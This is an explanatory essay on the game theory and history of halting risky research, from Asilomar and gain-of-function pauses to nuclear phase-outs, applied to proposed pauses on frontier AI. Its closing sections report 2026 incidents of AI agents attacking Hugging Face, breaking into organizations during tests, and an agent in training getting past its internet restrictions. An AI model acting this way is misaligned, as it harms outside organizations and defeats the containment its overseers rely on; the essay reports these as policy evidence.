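The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any of ten bodies can block a beneficial technology, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is again a 40% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that all the others support. Similarly, if a treaty let any one of ten countries prolong a halt on AI, the halt could continue after the reasons for it no longer applied.

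Majority rule guards against both mistakes. If at least six of the ten had to agree before anyone could take the harmful step or block the beneficial technology, the chance of error would be about three in a million. The chance would be much higher if the actors tended to make the same mistakes, but a majority would still be safer than letting any single actor decide.

Actors who can't vote can adjust their own standards. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act or veto alone should be more reluctant to do so. In one version of their model, the true value of a step and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one actor can take the step, that actor should do so on any estimate above zero. If two can, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, each should wait for one above 1.

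*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, defends people who act without society's consent. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Scientists and reformers have often done good by ignoring the majority. That record supports letting developers go ahead alone when others can repair the damage, but it provides little evidence about steps that could end in extinction.

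### Obstacles inside a country

A national government can change the payoffs for companies by fining those that build. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a fine of 9 would leave a company that builds alone with −2 instead of 7, and one that joins a race with −11 instead of −2. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival does. No world government can fine countries in the same way. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, and compares domestic regulation to the way governments already regulate aircraft and medicines.

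The legislature still has to pass the fine. According to 80,000 Hours, two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. But a popular policy can lose if its opponents are better organized, which the economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 by how much each member of a group has at stake. Suppose a pause would cost five companies $10 billion each and be worth $500 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $150 billion and the companies would lose $50 billion. But a company with $10 billion at stake can employ lobbyists all year, while hardly anyone will spend a week studying a bill to gain $500.

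Citizens may stay passive even if their lives are at stake, because one letter to a senator hardly changes the outcome and a safer policy benefits everyone, including those who don't write. Companies don't always oppose regulation, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A large developer can afford inspections that would ruin a small one, so its support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule makes anyone safer.

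People who aren't born yet can't vote or lobby, so a government that answers only to present voters has little reason to wait longer than those voters want, even if a longer wait would give humanity a better chance of survival. Elections may shorten the wait further, because a politician who supports a pause has to defend delayed products and lost jobs within a few years, and can't show that the pause prevented a catastrophe.

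Opponents of a pause worry that it would never end, and there are precedents. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. An agency running an AI pause would have staff and a budget to protect, and established companies might be glad that nobody could overtake them. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless legislators renew it. These clauses make a permanent pause less likely, but companies that want the pause to end then need to defeat only one renewal, and a rival country may wait for the expiry date.

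### Is AI an arms race at all?

People who want their own country to race to AGI usually see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lays out their view in a payoff table before arguing against it. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a country that holds back only hurts itself unless someone can enforce an agreement.

Grace thinks "arms race" is a poor description of AI for anyone who believes AI could well kill everyone. In an ordinary arms race, the country with more weapons gains something, but nobody gains by being first to build a machine that kills its makers. People also avoid many things, such as eating sand, without a treaty or enforcement, because they don't want to do them. If governments came to see a certain kind of AI as almost certainly fatal, they might need little more than good information to avoid it.

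She also objects to the habit of considering only what the United States could do. If only the fear that China would press ahead keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger. It could propose that both countries slow down and expect the Americans to agree. This assumes that the fear is the real obstacle and not an excuse.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that nobody should simply assume that rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, though he doesn't claim that the incentives favor slowing down. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your country is sure the rival will rush, it should rush too, because it gets a lower risk and a world order it prefers. If it expects the rival to hold back,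 rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

Whether rushing is worth that extra risk depends on how bad it would be to live under the rival's order. Suppose a world led by your country is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a world led by the rival is worth v. Carlsmith values the world in which neither rushes somewhere between 1 and v, and we can use the midpoint, (1 + v)/2. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, so restraint is better if v is more than 1/9. Rushing is therefore the better choice, even if the rival doesn't rush, for someone who thinks permanent rule by the rival would be nearly as bad as extinction, but not for someone who thinks it would be merely unpleasant. People who agree on every probability in the example may still disagree about whether it is a prisoner's dilemma, because they value the rival's rule differently.

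Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that differ in ability. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If the states consider a loss of control bad enough compared with the prize for winning, both pause out of self-interest. If they worry too little about it, both race, and the temptation to race is strongest when their abilities are nearly equal. Between these extremes, in some cases both would pause if they trusted each other, and in others the leader pauses while the weaker state races to catch up. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing attractive in more cases, since neither side can be confident of winning.

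Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests. They concede that the room for one looks limited now, but expect it to grow because concern about AI is rising. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The model also assumes that a pause removes all risk, which is generous because safety research might fail. But it doesn't depend on goodwill between the states, so distrust of China or the United States is not a reason to dismiss it.

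Expecting a race can also cause one. In a stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, a government that announces that its rival will certainly cheat gives the rival a reason to build. Carlsmith therefore wants governments to signal that they are willing to hold back if others do. Such a signal wouldn't work on a rival that sees no danger, but a government that assumes the worst won't find out whether its rival would have held back.

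### If only the cautious stop

Voluntary restraint removes the most cautious developers from the race. If five developers put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%, and everyone with an estimate of 10% or more stops, the two who remain are the least worried and probably also the least willing to spend time and money on safety. They now build the most capable models and can hire the researchers who want to keep working on them, while the developers who took the danger most seriously no longer decide how those models are built. In Carlsmith's example, a cautious country that drops out while its rival rushes ahead raises the risk of extinction from 50% to 60%, and any survivors live under the rival's order.

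If the careless developers answer to a dictatorship, the loss could be permanent even if humanity survives. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to a halt partly for this reason. According to Roussel and colleagues, it noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, soon after public figures called for a ban. Carlsmith wants a great deal of effort put into making restraint possible, but he thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage.

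A developer that pauses while its rivals continue soon loses its lead. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A general pause might slow algorithmic progress, but AI that does research could speed it up. 80,000 Hours notes that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but the same pause could leave it several months behind a competitor whose AI does all the research.

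This is a strong case against stopping alone for long, but it doesn't rule out every pause. A developer six months ahead can spend that time on safety and still be level with its rivals at the end. The argument also doesn't count against a halt that binds careless developers as well, if governments can agree on one and check that everyone complies.

The argument for racing also assumes that the cautious developer is much safer than its rivals. Grace argues that careful people gain nothing by winning the race if they don't know how to make the result safe enough to survive. Nearly every developer can think of itself as the careful one. If two companies each believe that the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds first and 60% if the other does, at least one of them is wrong, but both will use the belief to justify racing. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a country that races makes its opponents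 more likely to race, which leaves everyone less time for safety.

Dropping out of the race can be the best move even against a rival that never slows down. In one of Grace's examples, you and your rival are equally likely to win if neither of you spends anything on safety. If you put all your effort into safety, the rival is certain to win, but half of the benefit of your work carries over to its AI. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom in this example, and the rival is somewhat more likely than you to use a victory badly. Grace finds that you should still put everything into safety, because winning with no safety work is worse for you than the rival winning with half the benefit of yours. This result depends on the rival using your safety work, and a rival that sees no danger might not use it.

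## What happened when research was halted in other fields?

Biologists and governments have halted or restricted research several times in the past fifty years. These cases give some real evidence about who complies with a halt, how it ends and what its downsides are, whereas models of AI races depend on invented numbers.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a relative of the bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus can cause tumors in rodents, and nobody knew whether the altered bacteria might escape and give people cancer. Berg put the experiment off. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces a first conference on such hazards, held in 1973, to Mertz's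 plan.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as creating self-copying DNA with genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second as joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors. The rest of molecular biology could continue. No government ordered the halt, but scientists appear to have observed it everywhere.

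The halt lasted seven months. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California from February 24 to 27, 1975, to discuss "appropriate ways to deal with the potential biohazards" (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). They replaced the halt with rules that were stricter for experiments suspected of being more dangerous. Scientists would do riskier experiments in more secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside, and would not do the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how a European organization of molecular biologists helped shape the rules on both sides of the Atlantic.

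Researchers then tested the danger directly. In 1979 a team put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into weakened bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that they were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules as such results came in, and human insulin made by altered bacteria went on sale in 1982. The scientists had learned about the hazard without exposing the public to it, and supporters of an AI pause hope to do the same.

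They also had little money at stake. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says the techniques had "as yet" no practical application but were likely to have important ones. Commercial pressure grew once companies took an interest. In 1977 a team in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA before the NIH had certified it as safe for the purpose. The team later destroyed the material and started again.

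The Asilomar organizers left weapons largely out of the discussion. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained the threat. A month after the conference, on March 26, 1975, the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organized Asilomar, while states made the convention. The treaty was legally binding but included no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a huge weapons program, because it wanted the weapons and expected to keep them hidden. The program was nearly exposed in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant and killed more than 60 people. By contrast, the voluntary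 research halt held among academics who published their work.

### Viruses made more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. Most of it is harmless, but in 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin reported changing a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work could reveal which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape. Nobody could say how likely an escape was or how much the experiments helped.

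Flu researchers agreed among themselves in January 2012 to pause experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In 2014 US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom. That October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. About 20 projects were affected, and the NIH later exempted roughly half.

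The government ended the pause in December 2017, after commissioning a long study of risks and benefits and setting up a panel to review proposals. The study compared types of experiment, but the absolute chance of an accident remained in dispute. The government had promised to maintain the pause until it had a policy, which it could write without settling how dangerous the work was. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has a similar weakness, because it would last until a review process is running, and that process can start before anyone knows how to judge what it reviews.

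The policy has kept changing. The Biden administration issued broader rules in 2024, to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that stopped federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran and suspended it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. He gave them 120 days, and they missed the deadline. Meanwhile the NIH suspended dozens of projects, and scientists complained that some of them, including work on tuberculosis, were not dangerous in the order's sense. When the definition is vague, a halt can stop much more research than officials intended.

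The funding pause was easy to enforce because the researchers depended on a single source of money, but it did not bind foreign governments or private companies. Chinese researchers went on studying bat coronaviruses, partly with American grants. People still disagree about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident or an infected animal, so nobody has established whether restricting such research would have prevented it.

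### Gene-edited babies

CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it fairly easy to edit human embryos. If an edited embryo becomes a child, that child can pass the changes on. Nobody knew how often the method would cause unwanted changes, or how those changes would affect later generations. *Trust in Science* notes that scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s: colleagues talked informally, published a call for a ban on certain uses, and then held a larger conference, in Washington in December 2015. The conference declared it irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed, but allowed that laboratory research could continue. Many countries also had laws against such pregnancies, but no treaty covered the whole world.

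In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had kept the work from the public, though several foreign scientists knew of his plans. A third child from the experiment was born later. China had no law written for the case, but in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practicing medicine illegally.

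This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since thousands of people had the skill to try. But the experiment did not end scientists' restraint. Most scientists condemned it, 18 researchers and ethicists from seven countries called for a formal moratorium in 2019, and China tightened its laws. By the end of 2025, no other scientist had credibly reported such a birth, though a few companies had started to prepare for one. Preventive, for example, announced that it had raised $30 million for embryo-editing research.

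Whether this counts as success depends on how much harm one breach can do. He Jiankui's experiment put three children and their descendants at risk, and the rest of the world had time to react. A ban that stops nearly everyone works well for gene-edited babies, but it would be much less reassuring for a technology that could kill everybody the first time someone used it.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

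European governments halted new genetically modified crops without passing a law. The European Union stopped approving them after October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labeling and tracing ingredients. They cited unknown effects on health and wildlife. New applications stalled, but crops approved earlier remained legal.

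The EU adopted the new rules and approved an insect-resistant sweet corn in May 2004. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had applied a de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003 and had thereby caused "undue delay". It also ruled against bans by six EU countries, because the countries hadn't based them on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether precaution is general international law, and it did not forbid the EU to require approval before sale. A government that halts imports of an AI product would therefore be in a stronger position if it had first assessed the danger and kept processing applications.

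Farming barely changed after the moratorium ended. For most of the time since, the only modified crop that European farmers have grown commercially is a type of corn approved in 1998, and most EU countries used a 2015 law to ban its cultivation. In 2010, the European Commission reviewed 130 projects by more than 500 research groups and concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. Opponents of an AI pause can reasonably cite this case because the restrictions largely stayed even after governments met their stated condition for lifting the moratorium and evidence of safety accumulated. European consumers had plenty of other food, so few voters had a strong reason to object to the restrictions.

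### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like gloves. Proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Nobody can make one yet, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that making one might be catastrophic. Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. If it found enough food it could use, it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

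The group estimated that building a mirror cell was at least a decade away, and asked scientists not to try unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some members had been working toward mirror cells and gave up that goal. The group wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, since these can't reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research to restrict, and a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells. Some researchers thought it would be premature to restrict earlier steps, such as making a mirror ribosome, the machine that a cell uses to make proteins. A mirror ribosome would be useful for producing drugs but would also be a large step toward a mirror cell. At the end of the year the restraint was still voluntary, and it had not been tested because nobody was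 close to building a mirror bacterium.

The scientists acted on mirror bacteria while stopping was still easy, as Collingridge would have advised. They could also reason from established biochemistry, which gives their forecast a firmer basis than forecasts about superintelligence have. A ban on mirror bacteria takes nothing away from anyone today. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence also want to stop something before it exists, but the systems leading toward it are already products.

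### When stopping cost lives

Most of those halts delayed research with few immediate users, but millions of people depended on nuclear power when governments shut it down after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. Economists have measured the effects of those shutdowns.

Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the 2011 Fukushima accident. Power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, and electricity became more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that people used less electricity as a result and that more of them died in very cold weather. According to the economists' summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prices rose by only about 10% in regions that had used little nuclear power, but by up to 40% in those that had depended on it.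 This difference let them test whether cold weather became deadlier as electricity got more expensive. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities from 2011 to 2014.

In the same summary they compare this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation. The total of 1,362 is slightly more than the deaths in the cities, but the cities contain only 28% of the population. If the rest of the country suffered at the same rate, higher prices killed about 4,600 people. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier version of the article, states in its abstract that ending nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. The published abstract omits this.

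That comparison isn't quite right anyway, because the shutdown could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. Judging the shutdown would require comparing the deaths from higher prices with the deaths it might have prevented in future accidents, which are much harder to estimate. Evacuating people was also a precaution, so some of the evacuation deaths may count as deaths from precaution rather than from the accident.

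Germany's case is easier to judge because economists have estimated both sides. It closed ten of its seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) uses hourly data and machine learning to estimate how much electricity each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. It estimates that the closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. Air pollution from the extra fuel killed more than 1,100 people a year by the paper's preferred estimate. A separate method, based on air-quality monitors near the plants, put the cost of these deaths at $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion, which implies about 540 deaths at the value the paper places on a life.

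An earlier version of *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* put the total cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year. The 2022 journal version lowers this to between €3 billion and €8 billion, but still concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

A breakeven calculation supports them. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years. Suppose a similar accident in Germany would cost €600 billion. A phase-out costing €3 billion a year then breaks even only if the closed reactors would have had such an accident at least once in 200 years. At €8 billion a year, the threshold is once in 75 years. The world has had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate,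 ten reactors would have one about every thousand years, so they would have to be five times as dangerous as the average reactor to reach even the lower threshold. This calculation leaves out the savings on nuclear waste, but Jarvis and colleagues say that even the largest estimates of the savings on accidents and waste together are far below $12 billion.

Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, because there is no accident record to estimate a rate from. But the studies show that the harm from a halt depends heavily on what people use instead. Germany could have avoided many of the deaths by closing coal plants before reactors, and Japan might have avoided some by helping people pay for heating. A pause on training frontier models would be less disruptive than either shutdown, since people could keep using existing models.

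In a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. People remember Fukushima, but a death from air pollution looks like any other death from heart or lung disease. Voters could overlook the harms of an AI halt in the same way.

### How often do warnings prove false?

Two nuclear shutdowns are too few to establish whether governments are usually too cautious. The European Environment Agency has published two large collections of case histories on governments being too little cautious. The first, from 2001, described 14 hazards that people had recognized early but that governments had done too little about. Asbestos is the best known. British factory inspectors warned about its dust in 1898, but Britain didn't completely ban it until 1999. According to a Dutch estimate cited in that volume, the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 deaths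 and illnesses if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when its link to a rare cancer was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993.

The editors of the 2001 volume also asked industry for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable. So the second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), includes a systematic search. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that it didn't exist. Counting the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

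| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The supposed link between a measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution traded one danger for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

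Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. The list doesn't establish this, partly because 32 of its cases are unsettled. Of the 64 cases in which the danger was real, false or unsettled, false alarms would make up 6% (4 cases) if all the unsettled dangers turned out to be real, and 56% (36 cases) if none did. Genetically modified crops are among the unsettled cases, although the European Commission had published its reassuring review three years earlier.

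*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) made a more basic criticism of the journal article behind the chapter, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox said that the article counted some risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating a statistical association as proof of a cause, or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a fact. Such criteria can make a nonexistent danger look real, which might explain why so few false alarms turned up. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers could classify some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

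Their definition also misses some of the harm that precaution can do. Nuclear accidents are a real danger, so a halt to nuclear power doesn't count as a false alarm, even if it kills more people through air pollution than accidents would have. The vaccine scare doesn't count either, because no government restricted the vaccine, though frightened parents left their children unvaccinated. Judging whether a halt was a mistake requires comparing the harm it caused with the harm it prevented, not just establishing whether the danger was real.

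None of these collections is a random sample. Critics of regulation supplied the 88 cases, mostly in a few books and articles, so these were presumably the cases that looked most like false alarms. The fact that so many involved real dangers therefore supports Hansen and Tickner's argument. But critics could only list alarms they had heard of. If a company dropped a harmless product because it expected a ban, nobody may learn that the product was harmless. The European Environment Agency chose its histories of delay because the harm had become obvious. To estimate how often warnings prove right, researchers would need a list of all the warnings people gave at some earlier time, including those since forgotten.

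Generalizing from the four false alarms is also risky because regulators, as Hansen and Tickner themselves note, are slow, face challenges in court and try hard to avoid acting without good evidence. A government that halted research on much weaker evidence than usual would probably have more false alarms than the record suggests.

Only one of the four false alarms involved holding back a technology. US regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food. They required a warning label on saccharin, and they got farmers to plant extra corn in response to a corn disease. The fourth false alarm led to a rushed vaccination campaign. In January 1976 a new swine flu infected twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and one died. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, so the government vaccinated 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but the vaccinations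 led to some deaths.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have kept the choice open with little loss of safety if no outbreak came. Some officials rejected the idea because they doubted that they could distribute the vaccine in time. They had reason to doubt it, since in 1957 doctors had used only about a quarter of the doses when a flu outbreak arrived. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what people knew, but they criticize the advisory meeting for never really discussing the alternative. A government considering an AI pause could make the same mistake by treating a pause and full-speed development as its only choices.

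### How AI compares

The table compares the research halts with frontier AI on five features that affect whether restraint lasts. The entries are rough judgments of conditions at the time of each halt.

| Case | Who could do the work | Visibility | Commercial value | Military value | Agreement among scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories | High, since academics published | Low, but rising | Real, but hardly discussed | Broad, for a short halt |
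| Enhanced viruses | Dozens of laboratories | High for public grants, low otherwise | Low | Some | Sharp division |
| Gene-edited babies | Thousands of people | Low until a birth | Modest | Very low | Broad |
| Modified crops in Europe | A few large firms and many farmers | High | High | Very low | Division over the need for a halt |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Fairly high | Very low | Doubtful, since they could harm the user | Fairly broad |
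| Frontier AI | Several companies and at least two governments | High for large data centers, low for the work inside | Very high | High | Sharp division |

The small number of frontier AI developers is the most encouraging fact for supporters of a halt, because a few companies with huge data centers would be easier to watch than thousands of people with the skill to edit an embryo. But as computing power gets cheaper and algorithms improve, more developers may become able to train dangerous models. Gene editing similarly became available to more people when CRISPR replaced slower and more expensive methods.

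A halt on AI research would be harder to verify than the size of the data centers suggests. Inspectors who can see that a building is using a lot of electricity don't know whether its computers are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The Soviet biological weapons program was hard to detect for a similar reason, because laboratories that make vaccines and laboratories that make weapons use much of the same equipment. Monitoring AI chips might help more than monitoring buildings, if governments could agree to it.

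Commercial value seems to be the largest difference between these cases and AI. Scientists agreed to stop cloning DNA from tumor viruses before anyone was selling products made that way, and agreed not to build mirror bacteria when nobody had a use for them. AI companies already have customers, investors and employees who would lose money. European governments did block a valuable product, genetically modified crops, but American seed companies and farmers bore much of the cost, and they and their government complained to the WTO. The largest losses from a US halt on frontier AI would fall on American companies.

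The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program suggests that countries may break a ban on research with military value, though it is only one case. Many countries kept to the Biological Weapons Convention, perhaps because germs are hard to control and can infect the side that uses them. Superintelligence would deter governments for the same reason only if they believed its makers couldn't control it.

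Scientists can agree on a halt without agreeing on the probability of disaster. The biologists of 1974 didn't know whether altered bacteria could cause cancer, and some thought the fear was exaggerated. But they accepted a short break on two kinds of experiment, with a meeting already planned to decide what should follow. AI researchers who disagree about extinction might accept something equally specific, such as stopping one kind of training run while outsiders test the containment around it. A halt that covers most of their field and has no date for a decision would be much harder for them to agree on.

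## Could a halt on frontier AI be agreed and enforced?

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered all the important developers, and a government moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* says the proposal would not stop other AI research or require companies to withdraw products already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed, but the developers did not pause, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

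The signatories thought people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that it will do good and that they can manage the risks. They wanted this confidence to be well justified, and greater when more is at stake. The standard requires sufficient assurance rather than proof, but it leaves open whose confidence counts, so a developer could call itself confident and continue.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, demands much more. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The prohibition is therefore a pause rather than an open-ended halt, but it could last a very long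 time because scientists are currently nowhere near agreement about safety. The statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus has to be. If 80% of researchers considered a design safe and the rest expected a catastrophe, both sides could claim that the wording supported them.

In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, since someone can want regulation and still want their own country to develop superintelligence first.

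The third appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", came in July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its 1,224 signatories, all employees of frontier developers, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (full text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the proposed tools as ways to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary".

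Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it. By one count that thezvi reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed. One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, said one reason to involve the government is that competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published another letter, in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to coordinate anyway.

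### What the companies stopped

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. A developer with this policy stops only when it has little to lose by stopping, as the models of AI races would predict.

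Both leading companies nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company meant to release, and a delay of its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. It halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

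OpenAI's next pause, in September, was broader. After an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses are evidence that a developer can interrupt its most valuable work when something goes wrong, but much weaker evidence that developers would accept a long halt. The August pauses lasted weeks, and each company chose what to stop and set its own conditions for restarting. The companies were also mainly fixing their security. A pause to find out whether a model is aligned would probably take longer, because the company would need to understand why the model looked for a gap in its network, which isn't necessary to close the gap.

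In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would then cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised to match it. The other two steps need rivals to agree, and Amodei has made clear that he wants AI to slow down rather than stop.

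Some outsiders doubt the companies' motives. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from an academic center at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that days before Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about the danger, but if Chinese officials think an American company wants a slowdown for commercial reasons, they are less likely to believe that the United States would keep to one.

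### Where Washington and Beijing stand

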